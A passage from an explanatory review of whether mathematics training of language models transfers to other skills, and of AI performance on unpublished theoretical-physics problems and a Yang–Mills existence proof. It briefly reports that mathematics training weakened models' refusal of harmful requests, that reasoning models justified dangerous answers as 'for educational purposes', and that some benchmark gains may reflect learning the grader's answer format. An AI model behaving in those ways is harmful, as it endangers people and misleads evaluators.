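$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},\qquad \text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

The index is positive if the other abilities improved along with mathematics and negative if they declined. The training method predicted the index better than a model's size or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning (practice with automatic checking) had consistently higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of worked solutions).

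But the 20 models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model. Another practised on the problems and was rewarded for right answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After practice |
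|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

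Both copies learned mathematics, but the imitating one lost much of its ability to do simple things.

For example, the copy that practised made relative gains of 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% on the four mathematics tests, an average of 176%. On the four tasks that need little reasoning, its gains were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. Its index is therefore $100\times 52/176$, or about 29%.

Nearly all of this comes from one test. The score on questions about a passage rose from 10% to 28%, which counts as a gain of 182% because it started so low. Without that test, the index would be under 5%. The index for other reasoning is about 84% when calculated from the published scores (Huan and colleagues give 79.6%), but only 15% without the planning test. The formula also gives misleading results when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, got an index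 of 742% for other reasoning although it had become worse at programming and medical questions.

The planning score is suspicious for another reason. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model on the same benchmark, and it scored 54.3% instead of 10.7%. The two groups probably posed the questions or read the answers differently. If so, much of the apparent gain in planning would come from the model learning to put its answer where the grading program looks for it.

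The gains in science and programming are more convincing because those scores started well above zero. Fifteen points in graduate-level science is a large gain from training in mathematics alone.

Huan and colleagues explain the contrast by how much each method changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which mostly strengthens things it already does. Imitation trains it to write like another model. They measured the change by checking how highly the original model would have ranked each word that a trained copy chose. The average shift was about one place after reinforcement learning and more than ten after imitation of the shorter solutions.

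One of the test prompts asks for a resignation email to the user's boss. Practice changed the ranking of 14 words in the reply, while imitation of long solutions changed 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard proof but not in an email like this.

### Five ways to teach mathematics

In the same month, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five training strategies. They used models by several developers and trained some of their own:

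1. **Reading more mathematical text.** One model that did this, DeepSeekMath, improved on six of eight general reasoning tests, by 2 points on average. Another, Rho-Math, improved on four and lost about 1 point on average.
2. **Imitating answers from mathematics, science and engineering.** After about 10 million questions and answers, a model improved on four tests and declined on three, with almost no change on average.
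3. **Imitating short mathematical solutions.** Two models trained this way both got worse on six of the eight tests.
4. **Imitating long solutions that include self-checking.** A model called LIMO learned from only 817 mathematical examples and improved on all six general tests it took, by 7 points on average and by 18 on a set of logic puzzles.
5. **Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.** A model with 32 billion parameters gained 9 points in logical reading and 12 in programming, but none in graduate-level science. A smaller relative with 7 billion gained 12 points in science and almost nothing in the other two.

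The baselines and some of the tests differ between strategies, so the figures don't give an exact ranking. But one comparison within the study used the same questions with long and short solutions. A model called s1.1, trained on 1,000 mostly mathematical questions with long solutions, gained about 5 points on average outside mathematics. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o shorten the solutions and trained a new copy of the original model on them. That copy ended up more than 6 points below the original.

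The questions were the same in both cases, so learning more mathematics can't explain the difference. The first copy had learned a way of working. LIMO's answers to logic questions grew from about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 2,300, and in the added text it checked its steps and tried other approaches. Training on 817 mathematics problems is much more likely to have taught the model to work through questions at length than to have taught it logic.

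### What carries over

Experiments in 2026 have made imitation look better and the role of mathematics look smaller.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the earlier result. After one pass through 20,480 long mathematical solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics and little better, or worse, at other things. They then continued training for eight passes. Scores on many tests outside mathematics fell at first but finished above where they had started, so stopping after one pass would have suggested that imitation doesn't transfer. Scores rose from 44% to 63% in graduate-level science, from 38% to 55% in programming, and from 64% to 69% in instruction-following.

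Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another way in which the usual comparison is unfair. A model that practises makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from all of them, while a model that imitates typically sees one solution. When they gave the imitating model as many examples as the practising one, about 138,000, it did as well outside mathematics, and it did better when the solutions came from a mixture of two sources.

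So the contrast that Huan and colleagues observed was real, but it came at least partly from the amount of training. However, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that when models were trained to find counterexamples, the reinforcement stage improved their results on other mathematical tests and the imitation stage did not.

#### A number game and an island of liars

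If training on mathematics mainly teaches models a way of working, the subject shouldn't matter much. Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Training on long solutions to the game, including false starts and corrections, raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 44% to 53% in graduate-level science and from 38% to 44% in programming. Training on varied mathematics problems with only the tidy final solutions raised the scores less, to 48% and 40%. The best results came from varied mathematics with the full working, so the content also matters to some extent.

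In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were all of one type, set on an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. Training on these raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 24 points, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics.

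A few thousand riddles about liars can't contain much algebra, so Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics from its earlier training text, and that almost any practice in reasoning was enough to make it use that knowledge. Transfer from mathematics to logic was weaker. Training in mathematics raised the logic score from 21% to 30%, whereas training in logic raised it to 98%.

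#### Learning to answer the question

Some of the gains are probably less interesting than they look. GPQA, the science test that Yang and colleagues used, is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Their untrained model scored about 10%, which means that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training in mathematics it scored 20%, which the paper reports as a gain of 9 points but is still worse than guessing.

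Hou and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Training in mathematics raised their model's average over twelve general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, but three of the tests account for about four-fifths of that gain. On one of them, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, the score rose from 9% to 46%. A model can't learn that much law and biology from mathematics problems, so it must have learned most of the answers earlier and failed to give them in the expected form.

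This problem mostly affects base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer questions. LIMO's gains are better evidence because LIMO started from a model that already followed instructions well.

#### Old strategies, used more often

Cheng and colleagues compared the approaches a model takes before and after practising mathematics by having each version answer 240 questions 16 times each. The trained version used an average of 2.7 approaches per question, down from 3.2, and only 13% of its answers followed an approach that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts.

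The same thing happens when models get many attempts. On the AIME 2024 contest, practice raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% and the trained one 83%. Practice made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, however, the trained model solved more problems with any number of attempts.

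Their theory of transfer treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Suppose that practice multiplies the odds of choosing one strategy over another by $k$ on a mathematics problem. On a different task, in the simplest case with a single training problem, the theory gives

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times k^{c},$$

where $c$ measures how similarly the model represents the two tasks. Say a model was equally likely to reason step by step or to answer from memory, and practice in mathematics made it reason step by step 90% of the time. Then $k=9$. On a task with $c=0.5$ the odds triple, so a model that started at 50% now reasons step by step 75% of the time. This helps if the task is a scheduling problem. It hurts if the task calls for a quick answer to a simple question, and the model may get worse at it without having forgotten anything.

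### Whether the experiments agree

They agree that practice in mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning. They disagree about how much, and sometimes about whether it does. The table gives the change in percentage points after training almost entirely on mathematics:

| Experiment | Science | Programming | Logic or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, practice | +15.1 | +10.9 | +54.7 |
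| Zhou and colleagues, LIMO | +5.1 | +1.2 | +7.7 |
| Ren and colleagues, long imitation | +19.2 | +17.6 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, practice | +9.0 | not tested | +9.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, practice, Qwen | +4.9 | +5.9 | +11.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, practice, Gemma | −2.2 | +0.3 | −4.3 |

The last two rows are the most useful, because Cheng and colleagues trained two different models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other declined. Every other row in the table is about a Qwen model, so the literature may mostly describe how Qwen models respond to training. However, Gemma's score on a standard mathematics test rose only from 81% to 83%, so it had little improvement to transfer to other subjects.

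Other results conflict more directly. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained copies of a newer Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries. For each copy, they calculated a floor that, with high probability, its accuracy on new problems would not fall below. Training on mathematics helped most, putting the floor for general knowledge almost 26 points above the original model's accuracy. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on the others. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it was the easiest to improve that way, and mathematics training helped science the least of the four kinds of training. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites a study in which mathematics training improved performance on logic puzzles by 13% but made coding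 3% worse.

The starting model probably explains much of this. Nearly any training in reasoning will bring out a skill that the model has but rarely uses, while the same training adds little if the model already uses the skill.

The harms are more consistent than the benefits. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen on mathematics made it worse at following exact instructions, using software tools and refusing harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also found that long reasoning made their models less safe. The models' reasoning would justify answering a dangerous question on the grounds that it was "for educational purposes". The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues' model lost 13 points in science when mathematics training came afterwards, but gained 2.5 when it came first.

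None of these groups trained a model on research mathematics or started from a model nearly as capable as those that made the discoveries of 2026. The experiments measured what happens when a weak model gets better at contest problems. Only a few companies could test whether learning to prove new theorems makes a strong model better at anything else, and they would have to compare two models that differ only in that training.

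### Why the scores rise together

The models that lead in mathematics usually do well in other areas too, even though the effect of mathematics training is so uneven. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

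A single number accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores across 39 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The number is a weighted sum of the scores, found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that chooses the weights to account for as much of the variation as possible. All the main benchmarks have positive weights of similar size, so the sum works as a measure of general capability.

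Other analyses give higher shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The share depends heavily on the choice of tests. Krakauer's benchmarks all use written questions about knowledge, mathematics, science and code, while Epoch AI's collection also includes tests that involve looking at videos or operating a computer.

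Models differ in a small but recognisable way that general capability doesn't explain. In Epoch AI's analysis, models that are good at long practical tasks and worse at vision and very hard mathematics score higher on the second component. The analyst couldn't interpret this until a colleague said, "it's Claude". Five of Anthropic's models had the highest scores on the component, and five of OpenAI's had the lowest. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but a later analysis supports it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that this pattern held for most generations of Claude, though by the spring the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for the two newest models.

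#### A common factor without any transfer

A strong common factor is compatible with no transfer at all. Suppose that each model's scores in mathematics and programming are

$$M=S+a,\qquad C=S+b,$$

where $S$ depends on the size of the model and its total training, and $a$ and $b$ are the results of separate work on each subject. If $S$ has a variance of 9 across models, and $a$ and $b$ are independent with a variance of 1 each, the correlation between the two subjects is $9/(9+1)=0.9$. Now a developer buys a million new mathematics problems and raises $a$ by 5 points. The model's score in mathematics goes up by 5 and its score in programming doesn't move.

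Epoch AI names training compute and release date as common causes of scores across its benchmarks. Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over the years and analysing only how far each model lay above or below it. The common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still large, but models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and budget, and this adjustment does not correct for those differences.

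Krakauer also argues that separate specialisms underlie the common factor, because most benchmarks correlate negatively with one another once he removes it, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is weak evidence, since the common factor is almost a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting the average from five unrelated scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so they correlate at −0.25 with one another even if there are no specialisms.

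Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and companies pay to improve all of them because customers want all of them. Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, without a matching lead in mathematics, is weak evidence for the contingent world. Companies also buy specialised practice tasks for one industry after another, which they wouldn't need to do if training on mathematics problems were enough. The training experiments fit a world in between, where working carefully carries over to many subjects but most other skills don't.

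### Transfer in people

Zhou and colleagues open their paper by saying that learning to solve mathematical problems improves general reasoning in people, which many teachers also believe. The paper cites two reviews for this claim, one about arithmetic in the brain and one about why spatial and mathematical skills go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman found links of this kind between skills in 1904, when he noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Krakauer, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and the factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

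Although people's abilities share a strong common factor, experiments have mostly found that training one ability does not improve the rest. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, even to tasks that looked almost the same. They concluded that practising one task helps with another to the extent that the two share specific elements.

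More than a century later, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled the results of many studies of far transfer, or transfer between tasks that have little in common. In their 2016 analysis, children who took chess lessons improved in mathematics and reading by about a third of a standard deviation more than children who didn't. But hardly any of the studies had given the other children something equally new and exciting to do. In their later reviews, which also covered music lessons and memory training, the effect was smaller in studies with better comparison groups, and close to zero in those with the best.

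This is the clearest reason not to infer transfer from correlations between benchmarks. People's abilities can be strongly correlated even when training one barely improves the others. There are several possible explanations. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. A newer theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow during childhood. If it is right, mathematical ability does help other abilities develop, but over many years, too slowly to show up after a term of chess lessons.

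#### Why human talent is a poor guide to models

We reasonably expect a person who is brilliant at mathematics to be good at learning other hard things. We have seen many such people, and all of them learned mathematics in roughly the same way, with similar brains and a few years of study. A model's developers, however, decide what it practises and how much. They can give it more contest problems than a person could read in a lifetime and no practice in negotiating a lease, in which case its skill in mathematics is mostly evidence of what they chose to train it on rather than of how well it would learn other things.

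People also don't lose simple abilities by studying. A student who spends a year on algebra can still answer a question about a short story. But the model that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation became much better at mathematics while its score on such questions fell from 10% to under 2%.

Weak far transfer in people doesn't show that it must be weak in models. Someone who starts chess lessons already knows how to check their work and try another approach when they get stuck. A base model has been trained on millions of documents that show both, but it does neither reliably, so a few hundred examples can make a large difference. But a model can gain in this way only once. The leading models of 2026 already reason at length and check themselves, whatever the subject, so any further transfer from training them on more mathematics would have to come from the mathematics itself. The experiments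 give much less reason to expect that.

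## How well AI now calculates in theoretical physics

A simple way to find out how far the best models' mathematical skill extends to physics is to give them physics problems and mark the answers. Experiments on small models can't settle the question. In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, tried a leading model on a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he had expected, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Raju and his colleagues then asked other physicists for similar problems.

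They ended up with 50 problems. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of them without human hints, for under $3 each on average.

### Fifty unpublished problems

The group asked for problems related to current research whose answers were known, easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. It advised anyone with an important result to publish it instead of submitting it as a problem.

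Some contributors sent results from their research notes, but contributors more often changed something in a calculation from one of their recent papers. They could solve the new version by adjusting their own code, but anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it, rebuild the calculation and adapt it. Supervisors often give exercises like this to new graduate students, and researchers sometimes turn them into minor papers. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve a problem in about a day, while experts in neighbouring specialities would take considerably longer.

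The problems cover eleven areas, from quantum field theory to biological physics. In one, the laws of electromagnetism are slightly changed, and the solver must find three moments in an electron's motion, in attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second) to four decimal places. In another, the solver must find the best strategies for a game where two players hide in three holes and take turns ordering air strikes. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. They kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations, not a set chosen to make AI fail.

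A program marks the answers, whereas people judged the proofs in the First Proof mathematics challenge. Formulas are awkward to mark automatically because the same formula can be written in many ways. For example, $\sin 2x$ equals $2\sin x\cos x$. The group therefore had the agents put numbers into their formulas. At $x=0.7$ both of these give 0.985, and a wrong formula would almost certainly give something else. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. In the final version, the agent gets a refractive index, a coupling strength and other values, and has to calculate two numbers. Some prompts also include values that don't matter, so the agent has to work out which ones to use.

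### A black string with one dimension fewer

One of the problems is to find a black hole's Page time. A black hole becomes entangled with its surroundings, which means that neither can be fully described without the other, and physicists measure the amount of entanglement as an entropy. This entropy grows at first but can't grow forever, and the Page time is when it stops growing.

Holography, a method from quantum gravity research, turns this into a geometry problem. The entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest suitable surface in a space with an extra dimension. Here the space contains a black string, a black hole stretched along one direction, and lies between two membranes called branes. The branes meet at an edge, the defect.

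Two kinds of surface start at the defect. One ends on a brane, and its area $A_{\text{brane}}$ stays the same. The other goes through the black string's horizon to the defect on the far side, and its area $A_{\text{horizon}}(t)$ grows with time. Only the smaller area counts, so the entropy is

$$S(t)=\frac{\min\{A_{\text{brane}},\,A_{\text{horizon}}(t)\}}{4G},$$

where $G$ is the strength of gravity. The Page time is when the two areas are equal. To calculate it, a physicist would take four steps:

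1. Find an earlier paper that solved a similar problem in a five-dimensional spacetime.
2. Rework its equations for four dimensions, as the problem requires.
3. Solve the new equations by computer. They have no exact solution and misbehave at both ends of the range, so the program uses a series expansion there. In between it uses "shooting": it guesses a missing starting value, calculates across to the other end, sees by how much it missed, and adjusts the guess.
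4. Compare the two areas and find the time at which they match.

Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, needed about a day to adapt his calculation. He and his colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few experts could have done it, and that it would have taken them several days.

The weaker agents chose roughly the right method but, unlike Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't check whether it fitted the case. With web access, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the five-dimensional paper without changing them. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of shortest curves, which would have been right in three dimensions, instead of the areas of smallest surfaces.

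### The scores

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents running in ordinary coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without, on a virtual machine with 4 GB of memory, less than most laptops have. The time limit was eight hours per problem, or 20 hours for one set of linked problems.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
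|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $1.80 (subscription) |

No other agent solved the one problem that Astra missed with web search. Opus made subtler errors than the weaker agents. In a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, it used the starting conditions from a published paper instead of those in the prompt. Without web search, it couldn't read the paper and didn't make this mistake.

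Such small differences between the two tracks are surprising, because many problems depend on formulas from the literature that the prompt doesn't supply. One uses notation that a person could understand only by looking up another paper. The agents solved such problems offline, so they must have memorised a large part of the physics literature. The answers themselves were unpublished, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but it does make the test a much better measure of whether an agent can carry out a known method than of whether it could have invented one.

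One run of 50 problems is also a small sample. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to almost 100%. With web search, Astra and Opus differed on three problems, and Astra got all three right. If the two agents were equally good, one of them would still get all three right a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't establish which is better. GLM's odd improvement without the web comes largely from the linked problems, in which one early sign error spoiled several answers.

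A high score is expected under both main views about mathematics. General intelligence should carry over to physics, and so should skill gained by practicing on problems with checkable answers, when the physics problems have such answers too, especially if developers trained on them directly. Astra's score therefore does little to show which view is right, though it rules out the idea that the skill is limited to mathematics.

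### Mistakes in the answer key

Astra's score at first seemed to be just under 90%. The group gave it the experts' solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. According to Kagan-Kans, Astra's response placed the mistakes in the experts' solutions instead. The experts found and corrected subtle errors in their work, after which Astra's answers matched theirs in all but one case. If "just under 90%" means 44 or 45 problems, then four or five of the experts' 50 original answers were wrong.

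One of them was by Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin. He now gives Astra one of his old papers every day to check for errors, and says it finds something to comment on in nearly every one.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The experts' errors support this, though contributors may have checked a side calculation for a benchmark less carefully than one they meant to publish. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, so the group can't rule out that answers leaked to AI companies. But on the problems the experts got wrong, a model that had memorised a leaked answer would have repeated the mistake, and Astra didn't.

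Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a model's errors never match them. A model that is right half the time will appear to fail on 55% of the problems, and about 9% of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will appear to fail on 11.8% of the problems, but 83% of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong, so researchers might spend months looking for a weakness that the model doesn't have.

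Published scores seem to have made AI look worse at physics than it was. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists regrade the models' work for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They found broken evaluations and concluded that the leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

AI has still improved enormously since the previous autumn. *CritPt*, a benchmark released in September 2025, has 71 challenges modelled on a beginner's first research project and divided into about 190 smaller tasks, according to Epoch AI. More than 50 physicists wrote the problems, all previously unpublished. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed some promise on the smaller tasks but had minimal success with whole challenges. Raju's group thinks its own problems are on average more advanced than CritPt's, yet its agents scored higher than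 agents in some other tests. Better models explain part of the difference. Faulty grading in other tests may explain some of the rest, and most other tests don't give agents all the tools they would have in real research.

Models improved quickly while the group was still collecting problems. In September Raju told a colloquium that leading models could solve about 60% of them. He doesn't plan a second version of the test, because contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could. He told Kagan-Kans that the test had reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". He added that one could still ask about open research, but that would no longer be an evaluation.

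#### The problem that no agent solved

The exception is to find the differential equation that produced a given curve. The equation may have at most five terms, with round-number coefficients between −1000 and 1000. It may not include time explicitly or any derivative beyond the first.

Recovering an equation from its curve is much harder than computing the curve from the equation, which is routine. If "round" coefficients are whole numbers, there are about $3\times 10^{16}$ ways to choose five of them, even before deciding what the terms are, and many different equations give nearly the same curve. The person who set the problem started from the equation, so they never had to search for it. The solution also involves some wordplay on the prompt, and Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question.

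The group kept the problem because researchers do sometimes have to find the physics behind slightly imprecise data, perhaps by relaxing a rule. That is a fair reason to include it, but one trick question is little evidence that agents are bad at finding laws in data. Testing that would require a set of inverse problems without tricks.

### Why better calculation had brought no breakthrough

Physicists quickly found uses for this skill. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches, according to Kagan-Kans. Another physicist reported that Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. That work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

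*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026) describes how physicists guided Claude through a long calculation about the strong nuclear force, starting from hand-drawn diagrams of the particle processes involved. They never saw it misapply the rules that turn each diagram into a formula. But Claude wrote the mass of the charm quark in two different ways in different parts of the calculation. The physicists found this trivial error when they checked how the results changed with the mass, and finding it required knowing what the answer should look like.

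All this has produced many papers. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that submissions of new papers in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Even so, by early December AI had not led any major discovery in physics.

Chandra and colleagues explain this by noting that the calculation comes late in a project. Theoretical physicists mainly try to construct theories of the physical world. They then need to ask good questions about a theory and turn those questions into something they can calculate. In the black-string problem, the agents only had to do the calculation. Other people had already discovered that entropy can be read off from areas. Raju, Karch and their co-authors had asked how information moves when the surroundings of a black hole also have gravity, and had found a model simple enough to work out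 an answer.

Research also rarely goes straight from a question to its answer. The first problem often turns out to be too hard, and a good physicist then finds a related one that is easier but just as interesting. In the group's experience, agents are not good at changing direction like this. They also seem to lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked to suggest new ones, they focus too much on details that people would find uninteresting.

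The explanation is plausible, and it matches mathematics, where people also still chose most of the questions. But the evidence for it is thin. Chandra and colleagues say that these are impressions they can't quantify, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they aren't making claims about the future. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that agents had been this good at calculation for only a few weeks when the group wrote its paper, and discoveries in physics usually take longer than that to make and recognise.

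### Mathematical physics

AI has had its most impressive results in mathematical physics, the part of physics that is most like mathematics. In most theoretical physics, an agent has no reliable way to tell whether it is right. There is usually no experiment to consult at first, and the arguments aren't formal enough for a program like Lean to check, as Hugging Face's *physics-intern* points out. The objects of mathematical physics, however, have exact definitions. Once somebody has written these down, an agent can prove a theorem or calculate a quantity without having to test the result against experiment.

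#### Nine loops

Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding up a series of ever smaller corrections:

$$A=A_0+g^2A_1+g^4A_2+\dots$$

Here $g$ measures the strength of the force, and $A_L$ is the "$L$-loop" contribution, named for the number of closed loops in its diagrams. Each additional loop makes the calculation much harder. For most real processes, calculating even two or three loops is a serious project.

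Physicists can calculate to much higher orders in planar $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. There they can often avoid the diagrams. They write the answer as a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, then use symmetries and special cases to determine the coefficients. They use any conditions left over to check the result. In April 2026 Lance Dixon presented a new calculation of this type that reached eight loops, described in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026). Calculations of the theory's simplest scattering process, which involves six gluons, had also reached eight loops.

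In September, Anthropic published *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, an article by M. von Hippel with an addendum by Dixon. Chandra and colleagues cite it as a case of an agent solving a mathematically well-defined problem on its own. In physics, AI is now best at problems like this one, where the aim is completely clear, the methods exist, and the obstacle is an amount of careful work that would put most people off.

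#### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The most prominent result came in late October, when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the original theory in 1954, and versions of it describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have used the theory successfully for decades through approximations and computer simulations, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, but nobody had proved that the exact theory they were approximating exists.

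The difficulty is in a formula. To predict a measurable quantity $O$, a physicist averages it over every possible configuration of the field $A$:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{1}{Z}\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,\mathcal{D}A.$$

The action $S(A)$ sets the weight of each configuration, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. But a field has a value at every point of space and time, so this integral has infinitely many variables, and the usual definition of an integral doesn't apply. Replacing space and time with a grid of points makes the integral well defined. It is harder to prove that the answers approach a sensible limit as the grid becomes finer.

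"Something sensible" means a theory that satisfies a list of axioms. For instance, its predictions mustn't depend on which way the laboratory faces, and its probabilities can't be negative. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues used Lean to check that the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles never affect one another, meets such a list (*Formalization of QFT*). Yang–Mills theory is much harder because its fields act on themselves.

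OpenAI sent its proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee of five physicists and mathematical physicists. One of them was Arthur Jaffe, who wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, with Witten. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). There was also a Lean version, so the committee spent little effort on whether the steps were valid. Its statement of 3 November explains that it checked whether the definitions in the code agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

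The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, according to the committee's later statement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). The theory without interactions also satisfies axioms of this kind, so a proof that *some* theory satisfies them would be correct but almost worthless. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

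Here the experts had to settle what the formal statement should be after the proof had arrived, whereas number theorists had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that many other AI-written Lean proofs, including those OpenAI released in October, have not yet been systematically tested in this way.

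The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. This matters for judging AI's abilities, as well as for deciding who deserves the honour. If the central ideas were already in the literature, the model combined and completed them, much as it built on two mathematicians' approach to Navier–Stokes. Few people had tried to do this for Yang–Mills. 4 gravitons describes the problem as prestigious but neglected, because most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and it seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. A model has an obvious advantage here, because it can draw on both subjects and its work doesn't depend on career prospects.

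#### The mass gap

Existence is only half of the Millennium Prize problem. The other half is the mass gap, the claim that there is some fixed energy $\Delta>0$ such that every state of the theory except empty space has at least that much energy:

$$E\geq \Delta\quad\text{for every state other than the vacuum.}$$

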